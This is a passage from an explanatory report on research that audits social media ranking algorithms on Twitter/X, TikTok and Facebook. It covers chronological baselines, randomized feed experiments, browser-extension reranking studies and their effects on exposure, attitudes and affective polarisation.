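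TikTok has no obvious chronological equivalent to its main feed. One baseline in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) was the videos each bot saw before the feed had noticeably adapted to its interests. Auditors should publish the content's share of both the feed and the baseline, along with the ratio, because few users would notice a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of posts even though the share doubles.

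### Twitter's ranking against a chronological baseline

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, is among the most informative audits because it collected tweets through people's browsers and asked them about each one. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users who followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, using an overlay to hide them until the questions began. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered the same questions about every tweet.

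A chronological baseline accounts for whom people chose to follow, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that users like the angrier tweets from those accounts best and have no way to ask for them. Milli and colleagues therefore asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. The table gives the differences between the engagement-based and chronological timelines in standard deviations (SD).

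| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings towards own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

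Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological timeline, a ratio of about 1.2. The algorithm did not create a filter bubble, because the share of political tweets from the reader's opponents rose from 11% to 16%, while the share from the reader's own side rose only from 48% to 50%. Readers also felt slightly more sadness, anxiety and happiness with the algorithm's selection. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data did not support.

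Every significant result remained significant after a strict correction for testing 26 outcomes. Labels from the language model GPT-4 gave the same overall pattern as readers' own judgments. The last row of the table shows that participants valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall but its political tweets less, so a preference for those political tweets can't explain why the algorithm picked them.

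Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets already collected for each person as 1 if the person wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based timeline.

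But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer tweets by the other side, and hostility fell almost entirely because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, so asking people what they wanted to see made the feed calmer partly by sparing them criticism. Readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly between the stated-preference and engagement-based timelines. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

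The simulation could choose from only 20 tweets, half of which the engagement-based algorithm had picked. A platform could search a far larger pool and might find civil tweets from opponents that users would welcome. The audit also covered only one moment, by which time the algorithm had probably already influenced whom participants followed and what authors wrote. Those effects would also be present in the chronological timeline, so the true differences may be larger.

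### X's feed against users' own values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the full paper on the 715 X users described earlier. An extension collected participants' feeds in September and October 2024, and a language model trained on human judgments rated each post on the 19 values. The researchers looked only at posts from accounts the user followed and checked which ones the algorithm had promoted into "For You", which avoids the problem of the different pools.

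They then compared each user's ranking of values with the ranking of those values in the posts, by how common or how amplified they were. A correlation of +1 would mean that the two rankings match, and −1 would mean that one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts, so people follow accounts that roughly share their values. For amplification it was −0.15, which is the mismatch described earlier. That mismatch was modest on average and much greater for Democrats.

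| Comparison with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a preregistered replication, the correlation for amplified values was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). There therefore seems to be stronger evidence for a gap between the parties than for the claim that X's feed is misaligned for everyone.

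Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If Democrats more often reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm would learn to show them more such posts.

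The evidence for this mechanism is thin. The researchers had value ratings for 961 acts of engagement by 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of these, there were only about 65. For likes and reposts, the table shows the opposite of Stanford HAI's summary of the study, which said that users engage more with content they disagree with. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Epstein described the study as observational, and the paper calls for experiments to test the mechanism.

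### How long an audit stays valid

The day after the paper appeared, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the finding about replies "is no longer true". In his post, reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bier said X had known that angry replies led it to show people more posts of the same kind. He said that the previous month X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, which cut ragebait to roughly a tenth of its earlier level.

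The invented example of the friend's hiking photographs and the stranger's jibe shows how this could work. With a reply weight of 10, the photographs scored 0.40 and the jibe 0.82. Multiplying the reply part of the photographs' score by 15 raises their total to 0.30 + (10 × 0.01 × 15) = 1.80. The jibe stays at 0.82, so the photographs move back to the top.

Bier's post does not explain how X measured ragebait, so outsiders would have to repeat the audit to check the claim. The post does not refute the study, because it concerns a change made in July 2026 and the study's data come from autumn 2024. But the finding, published in August 2026, may have described a system that X had altered a month earlier. An audit describes the feed on the dates when researchers collected it. Anyone who relies on it later assumes that the ranking has not changed in a way that matters, and a platform can change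 a weight overnight without telling anyone.

Mosnar and colleagues repeated TikTok audits whose methods were more than three years old and got different results. The earlier audits had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but the new audit found that watching a video did. The feeds of two new accounts that behaved identically were only 10% similar, down from 35%.

The algorithm may not explain all of this. Users post different videos now, and the missing likes and follows may have distorted the new results. Results also depend on the measure used. When Mosnar and colleagues compared users in different countries, location appeared to change the feed enormously under a strict measure of similarity between videos' hashtags, but much less under a looser one. They recommend repeating audits regularly and publishing the code and the recommended videos, so that later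 researchers can tell a change in the algorithm from a change in what people post.

### Partisan videos on TikTok

The most extensive recent audit of a video feed is *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, by Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026). Every week from the end of April 2024 until the presidential election, they created 21 accounts and made them appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Of 567 runs, 323 succeeded and yielded about 284,000 recommendations. Three language models classified, by majority vote, the videos that had English transcripts, which were about a quarter of the total.

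Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side than the Republican accounts did, and most of it was negative. Videos attacking the account's own party made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts and 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts. Videos praising the other party were about equally rare for both.

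The skew towards Republican videos was considerably larger than public measures of popularity would predict. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on public data such as likes, comments and follower counts. TikTok also has private data, such as how long people watch, which may account for the rest of the skew. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the cause is the algorithm's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

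The training videos are another weak point. Eight of the 12 Democratic source channels belonged to elected officials, while the Republican ones belonged mostly to independent creators. TikTok may have inferred that the Democratic accounts were interested in official politics and the Republican accounts in popular commentators, which would produce different feeds without any partisan rule. The accounts were also at most a week old and posed as people aged 22 to 24, so the results may not hold for older or long-standing users.

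Other TikTok audits reported different results. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts driven by language models and found that feeds on US politics drifted towards the side opposed to the account's own. The researchers suggest that events in the country may have caused this. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tracked 2,753 political videos hourly and found no evidence that TikTok moderately or strongly suppressed the reach of either side on three contested issues. This second result is compatible with the election audit, because a video's total reach can be normal even if TikTok shows it to different people than expected. An audit designed to detect suppressed videos therefore can't settle whether recommendations are skewed, or vice versa.

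### Exposure without a measured change of mind

An audit that uses sock puppet accounts cannot measure belief change, because the accounts have no opinions to change. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their audit does not show whether the skew affected how anyone felt about the other party, which policies they favoured or whether they took part in politics. They also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content from their own side. This supports the exposure claim, though the sample was not representative. The survey did not ask whether users' views had changed.

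Milli and colleagues came closer, because real people reported feeling worse about their opponents after reading the algorithm's political tweets. Each person rated tweets from both timelines in random order, so this is good causal evidence about immediate reactions, but it does not show that the feeling outlasted the survey. Participants also had to consider every tweet, whereas someone scrolling through their feed may ignore most of them.

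A large difference in exposure can leave attitudes almost unchanged. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, researchers changed YouTube's recommendations for people who watched up to five videos in one sitting. The slanted version offered three videos from the same side as the one just watched and one from the other side, while the balanced version offered two of each. An exposure audit would easily have detected this difference, but its effects on polarisation were limited. One sitting is far shorter than ordinary use, so this result does not rule out a gradual effect. To look for one, researchers have to assign people to different feeds for weeks and measure their attitudes, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X.

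## Testing a platform's own algorithm by switching it on or off

Researchers can test how a platform's ranking affects attitudes by randomly assigning participants to either the platform's algorithm or a chronological feed, so that the two groups differ at the start only by chance. Participants answer a survey before the assignment and another some weeks later. If the groups' later answers differ by more than chance would explain, the feed caused the difference.

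### Assigned feeds, actual feeds and dropouts

Some participants will not stay on the feed they are given. Leaving them out of the analysis would be a mistake, because the people who switch back may be the ones who most disliked what they saw, and without them the groups would no longer be comparable. Researchers therefore keep everyone in the group the draw put them in and report the intention-to-treat effect:

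intention-to-treat effect = average outcome of everyone assigned to the algorithm − average outcome of everyone assigned to the chronological feed

This usually understates the effect on people who really changed feeds. If assignment affects people only through the feed they use, researchers can correct for that:

effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share of algorithm group using the algorithm − share of chronological group using it)

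If 90% of the algorithm group and 10% of the chronological group use the algorithm, an intention-to-treat effect of 0.08 SD implies an effect of 0.08 ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.10 SD on compliers.

Dropout is harder to correct for, because nobody knows what the missing people would have answered. Researchers can still work out how much it could have biased the result. If 80% of one group and 78% of the other answer the final survey, they remove the surplus by deleting the most conservative fortieth of the first group's answers, then recalculate the effect. Next they restore those answers, delete the same number of the most liberal ones, and recalculate again. The two results, known as Lee bounds, give the range of effects consistent with the uneven dropout, provided that being assigned to one feed rather than the other doesn't make some people more likely to stay and others less likely.

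### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

The best-known experiments of this kind came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics around the 2020 US presidential election. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The project's independent rapporteur, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

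Meta invited people to take part through a message at the top of their feeds in August and September 2020. About 194,000 Facebook users agreed, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. The altered feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December, and participants could answer up to five surveys before and after the vote. One experiment replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed on both Facebook and Instagram. Two other experiments were on Facebook. One removed all reshared posts, and the other moved down everything from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The table shows how each change affected the sources of the posts people saw on Facebook.

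| Facebook feed | Posts from like-minded sources | Posts from opposing sources |
|---|---|---|
| Usual algorithm | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological feed | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| Algorithm without reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Algorithm with like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported the chronological experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). People on the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil posts fell by almost half. Participants also saw more political content and more posts from moderate friends, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). But the two groups did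 not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or turnout.

Removing reshares gave a similar result. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), also by Guess and colleagues, reports that people saw far less political news and clicked on fewer partisan stories, but their opinions did not detectably change. Their knowledge of the news clearly fell, though it is less certain that this would happen among Facebook users in general, because the volunteers did not closely resemble them.

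Nyhan and colleagues changed the political mix of users' feeds the most. Their 23,377 participants made up 83% of those eligible. On a typical day, 143 of the 267 posts seen by someone in the control group came from like-minded sources, compared with 92 of 255 in the treated group. Most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning, because few people follow many sources from the other political side. Treated users also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts that remained. None of the eight main attitude measures changed significantly, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The researchers also looked for effects within subgroups, such as strong ideologues or people with little political knowledge, but none of the 272 estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests.

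These results rule out large effects over three months, but not tiny ones. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, a blog post by a researcher who had forecast the results, reports standard errors of at least 0.01 SD for survey outcomes in the chronological and reshares experiments. An estimate has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so these experiments would usually miss a true effect of 0.01 SD. The forecasts for survey outcomes were all 0.02 SD or smaller. The post reports one effect of the chronological feed, a fall of 0.035 SD in news knowledge, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.008 to 0.061. Iyer lists the same outcome as not significant, possibly because only one of the figures is corrected for multiple tests.

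Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons why such a large change in exposure had so little effect. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, people also hear about politics from television and friends, and opinions are hard to shift in the last weeks of a bitter campaign. Participants had also been using Facebook for years, and the experiment could not undo that earlier exposure. The researchers chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it for ethical reasons, and they warned that increasing it might polarise people more than reducing it would depolarise them.

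### A comparison feed that changed halfway through

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), a letter published in *Science* in September, disputes what the chronological experiment showed. It points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original paper did not report these changes. Facebook's normal algorithm therefore ranked the control group's feed for only part of the study.

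Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithm showed 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures caused a 24% cut, the normal algorithm would have shown roughly 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). That is still less than the chronological feed, but the gap is about half as large as the one reported.

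This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The emergency measures covered only part of the experiment, which makes the correction too large. But election misinformation may have surged at the same time and offset part of the drop, which would make the correction too small. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different alternative to Facebook's ranking might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues respond that this caveat does not cover a change in the control condition. Both points are fair. Randomisation still makes the comparison valid for the feeds people had that autumn, so the null results on attitudes hold for those months. But the experiment can't show how Facebook's ordinary ranking compares with a chronological feed. If the emergency measures made the algorithm less polarising than usual,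 the experiment would have understated the benefit of switching it off.

The criticism matters less for the other two Facebook experiments. In each, the treated and control groups both kept the ranking algorithm, so the emergency changes presumably reached both. Those changes may still have reduced the amount of inflammatory material that each treatment could remove.

Preregistering a study commits the researchers to a plan, but not the platform. The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could adjust its ranking to look better, and they want platforms to disclose major changes routinely.

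### Switching X's algorithm on

All three Facebook experiments took something away from people who were used to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues could test the opposite change because X let users choose between "For You" and the chronological "Following" feed. They needed only participants willing to change a setting, so they could run the experiment without X's cooperation.

The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 6,043 of them completed the first survey in July 2023. At that point, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds with equal probability, regardless of which they had been using. They then compared people who switched feeds with people who stayed, separately for each starting feed, so the study tested both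 switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

The average participant spent seven weeks in the study, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and returning. About 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time, and a browser extension confirmed the assigned setting for 89% of the smaller group who installed it. If 85% complied in both groups, correcting for compliance would divide the effects by about 0.7, though Gauthier and colleagues describe their corrected estimates as very similar to the originals. Dropout was almost identical for the two assigned feeds, at about 22%. It was slightly higher among people who had to change feeds than among those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%), but Lee bounds suggested this difference did not produce the results.

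The table gives the intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations. For the political attitudes, a positive number is a move in a conservative direction.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
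| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a significant effect at the 5% level on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarisation. Switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. For the combined index of attitudes, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of switching it on runs from 0.04 to 0.21.

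An effect of 0.12 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. In the raw answers, 25% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Unfavourable views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33% to 41%. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.1 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is medium, but these shifts appeared within seven weeks. Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all the change, although the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

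The content of the two feeds fits this pattern. The extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11% and 27%. The algorithmic feed also had a larger share of posts from political activists and entertainment accounts. The increase in conservative posts seems a modest cause for the change in opinion, so the reduction in conventional news may also have mattered. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the algorithm changed both at once.

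### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. When a user follows an account she discovered through "For You", its posts stay in her chronological feed. Someone who has had the algorithm on for years already follows such accounts. If an experiment switches her to the chronological feed, she loses recommended posts from accounts she doesn't follow but keeps posts from those she does, so the material that most influences her may hardly change.

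The researchers collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of people assigned to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of people who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm did not make people significantly more likely to follow liberal accounts. Among those who had started on the algorithm, switching it off did not significantly change whom they followed.

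The new follows also affected the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end of the experiment, people who had switched the algorithm on would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts on "Following" than people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the main effect. Only 556 people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, so a gap of 3.7 percentage points in following conservative accounts amounts to about ten people. The experiment shows that the algorithm changed both follows and attitudes, but not that the change in follows caused the change in attitudes. No participant was observed switching the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that its influence persists depends on combining results from two groups of people.

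Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some indirect support, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. A larger deactivation experiment before the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the preregistered threshold for significance. People who leave Facebook also lose photographs, messages and a way of passing the time, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of followed accounts.

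### Is the asymmetry real?

A significant effect in one direction and a non-significant effect in the other do not by themselves show that the two differ. The engagement results in the table illustrate this. If switching off exactly reversed switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. For engagement they add up to 0.14 − 0.055 = 0.085. The reported p-values imply standard errors of about 0.057 and 0.032, and because the two experiments involved different people, the standard error of the sum is:

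√(0.057² + 0.032²) ≈ 0.065

Switching the algorithm on had a significant effect on engagement and switching it off did not, but the data are compatible with two equal and opposite effects. The sum of the two estimates is 1.3 times its standard error, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

By the same test, the effects of switching on and off seem to differ for the index of political attitudes. The effects are 0.124 and 0.017, which add up to 0.141, with a standard error of about 0.049. The sum is 2.9 times its standard error, which would happen by chance about four times in a thousand.

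The cause of that difference is less certain, because the two experiments involved different kinds of people. The chronological feed was not the default, so most of the 24% who used it had sought it out. They were slightly older than the others, more often white and more often college-educated (63% against 56%), and they used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They accept that they could not do this for unmeasured traits. For example, people who want control over their feeds may react differently when they lose it. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), praised the design but raised the same concern.

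Since the algorithm was the default, many of the people who had chosen the chronological feed had probably already used "For You", so describing their switch to it as "initial exposure" may be misleading. The experiment measured what happened when they went back to it for seven weeks, which may differ from what happens to someone who has just joined X.

A better test would follow the same people through both changes. Researchers could switch the algorithm on for a random half of a group of people using a chronological feed, then after seven weeks switch it off for a random half of those people. If the shift in attitudes persisted in those switched back, it could not be explained by their being a different kind of user. Researchers could also ask some of them to unfollow the accounts they had followed while the algorithm was on, to see whether the shift then faded.

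### One platform, one summer

The direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023. The experiment began more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company, while criminal investigations into Trump dominated the news. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that X's algorithm promotes whatever is most engaging, which in that setting was more conservative. In a country where the most engaging accounts lean left, the same ranking could push opinion to the left. The researchers also could not know whether X had changed its algorithm during the seven weeks, so their experiment could have had the same problem that Bagchi and colleagues found at Facebook.

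Timing can even reverse an effect on behaviour. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate how much people would engage with prominent accounts under a chronological feed. Estimated engagement falls on average but rises in about a third of the months studied. Although these are modelled estimates of engagement rather than measured changes in opinion, they are a reason to repeat an experiment in another season before treating its result as a property of the platform.

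The differences between platforms also make it hard to say how far the X results explain the earlier ones from Facebook. The Facebook experiments could easily have detected an effect of 0.12 SD, so small samples alone don't explain their null results. The reason could be that users kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest. But Facebook users mostly connect with people they know, politics was a small part of their feeds, and the Facebook surveys did not focus on the priorities and news topics that changed on X.

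Switching X's algorithm on did not change affective polarisation, and neither did switching Facebook's off. The X estimate is precise enough to make an increase of more than about 0.03 SD in the combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation unlikely. The asymmetry between switching an algorithm on and off therefore gives no reason to think that the Facebook experiments missed a large effect on hostility between parties merely because they switched the algorithm off. Interventions other than switching between feeds may still change this hostility, as Piccardi and colleagues did by re-ranking hostile posts.

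### What switching off can measure

Suppose a user would score 50 on a scale of conservative attitudes if she had never used the algorithm. Seven weeks of it bring her to 52, and she stays at 52 after switching it off. An experiment that begins when she is already at 52 will find that switching off has no effect, even though the algorithm caused the whole two-point change. The two experiments measure different things:

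- effect of switching on = attitude after starting to use the algorithm − attitude without starting
- effect of switching off = attitude after stopping − attitude after continuing

The effects of switching an algorithm on and off are equal and opposite only if its influence disappears as quickly as it arrives. Switching it off can also have the larger effect. If a feed takes years to change someone's views but the change depends on constant reinforcement, turning the algorithm on for seven weeks would have little effect, while turning it off for seven weeks might have a large one.

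The appropriate experiment depends on the question. A regulator considering whether to make platforms offer a chronological feed needs to know what happens when existing users switch the algorithm off, and the Facebook experiments suggest that doing so for three months would do little to reduce polarisation. The same data can't show a historian whether ranking helped to form those users' opinions in the first place. Answering that question would require people who have not yet used the algorithm, and they are scarce on platforms where it is the default.

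Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content, because increasing it would have meant exposing people to something the researchers suspected was harmful. Gauthier and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using a setting already available to every X user.

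## Testing alternative rankings through a browser extension

Turning on X's algorithm changed several things in participants' feeds at once, so the experiment could not show which of them had shifted people's attitudes. A browser extension allows a more precise test. As well as recording participants' feeds, it can move, remove or add particular kinds of post in them, without the platform's help or permission.

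### How an extension changes a feed

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's servers and then displays them. The extension intercepts the batch on the way. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, give instructions and working code for doing this. In their own experiment on X, each batch went through six steps:

1. The extension caught the batch, typically 35 posts including five adverts, and sent it to the researchers' server.
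2. A small, fast classifier picked out the political posts in about half a second.
3. A larger language model, GPT-3.5, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post. If an answer took more than eight seconds, the server counted it as a no.
4. The server moved some posts up or down, or kept the original order if the participant was in a control group.
5. In some batches, the server added a survey question that looked like a post with a yellow background.
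6. The extension passed the batch back to the page, which displayed it as usual.

This added about three seconds when a participant first opened the feed. The control group's posts went through the same steps, so the delay cannot explain a difference between the groups.

Moving posts down is fairly easy. Piccardi and colleagues multiplied a post's position by its score and then by ten, so a post in third place with a score of 5 dropped 150 places. Participants could still reach it by scrolling further. An extension can also remove posts altogether.

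Moving posts up is harder, because the extension receives only the posts that the platform has already selected. If the platform chose them for engagement, researchers can't promote a less engaging post that the platform left out. They can add posts from elsewhere, but an invented post needs working like and share buttons, and a post copied from someone else's feed may make little sense out of context. The method also can't change the feeds of groups of connected users together, which researchers would need to do to study effects that pass between people.

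### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Piccardi and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the US presidential campaign. They accepted only people whose "For You" feeds contained at least 5% political posts, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. The 1,256 people who finished the study used X with an unaltered feed for three days, then with either an altered or an unaltered feed for seven more.

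The language model checked each political post for eight factors:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other party's supporters
- biased evaluation of political facts

A post with at least four factors counted as hostile or antidemocratic. About a third of the political posts participants saw met this standard, which suggests the threshold was fairly low. Dislike, distrust, unwillingness to mix and biased evaluation tended to occur together, so a post could qualify without supporting anything undemocratic. The version published in *Science* is titled *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), and "animosity"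 alone probably describes most of these posts better.

The study consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the server moved hostile posts down. In the other, it added hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same political leaning within the past day. The day after the study ended, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters.

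| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 points | −2.48 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero. From a pilot with 70 people, Piccardi and colleagues calculated that they would have a 95% chance of detecting a 2-point effect. The intervals imply standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.2, which would make the chance only about 50% in one experiment and 40% in the other. When experiments have so little power, significant effects tend to be overestimates. But the two experiments used different people and found shifts in opposite directions, as predicted. Combining them gives an average shift of about 2.3 points in the predicted direction, with a standard error of 0.76. If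 hostile posts had no effect, a shift at least this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. This is good evidence that hostile posts affect people's feelings towards the other party, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The two effects are surprisingly similar in size. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, roughly 17 of them hostile before the feeds changed. Moving posts down therefore removed about 15 hostile posts a day, while the other experiment added only about four. The added posts came from the 100 highest-scoring candidates, so they may have been unusually hostile. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ considerably.

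Like anger, sadness changed only in answers given in the feed. There, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more anger and 4 points more sadness. Calm and excitement did not change significantly. The position of the in-feed questions may partly explain why the effects appeared only there. When hostile posts were moved down, the question appeared where one of them had been, whereas the control group saw the question just after the hostile post. The in-feed results therefore reflect how people felt within moments of reading, or not reading, a hostile post.

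The researchers also measured support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and partisan violence, along with four other political attitudes. None changed significantly after correction for multiple tests, which fits the earlier evidence that warmer feelings do not by themselves strengthen democratic norms. Time on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly either.

These results come from one platform during one campaign. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary in which the political scientists Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that findings about Facebook may not apply to TikTok, and findings about Twitter four years ago may not apply to X today.

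### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested more rankings for longer. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose new rankings, and a panel of judges helped choose three. The organisers added two more. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X in a study of 9,386 Americans. Each ranking had about 1,300 to 1,450 participants, and the control group had about 2,700.

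Several of the rankings used bridging, which means favouring content that people on opposing sides both approve of. The five arms were:

- Uprank Bridging, which moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning;
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which also moved insults, threats and moral outrage down;
- Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that defied expectations about a party, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat;
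- Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would value;
- Add News, which inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

The table shows each ranking's effects compared with the control group. Polarisation and user experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level before any correction for multiple tests.

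| Ranking | Affective polarisation | User experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
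| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | – | – | – |

With the five arms pooled, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The estimates for its components are less certain. The thermometer gap fell by 1.48 points, which is significant only at the 10% level. Neither the warming towards the other side nor the cooling towards participants' own side is significant by itself, so the experiment can't establish how much each contributed to the fall.

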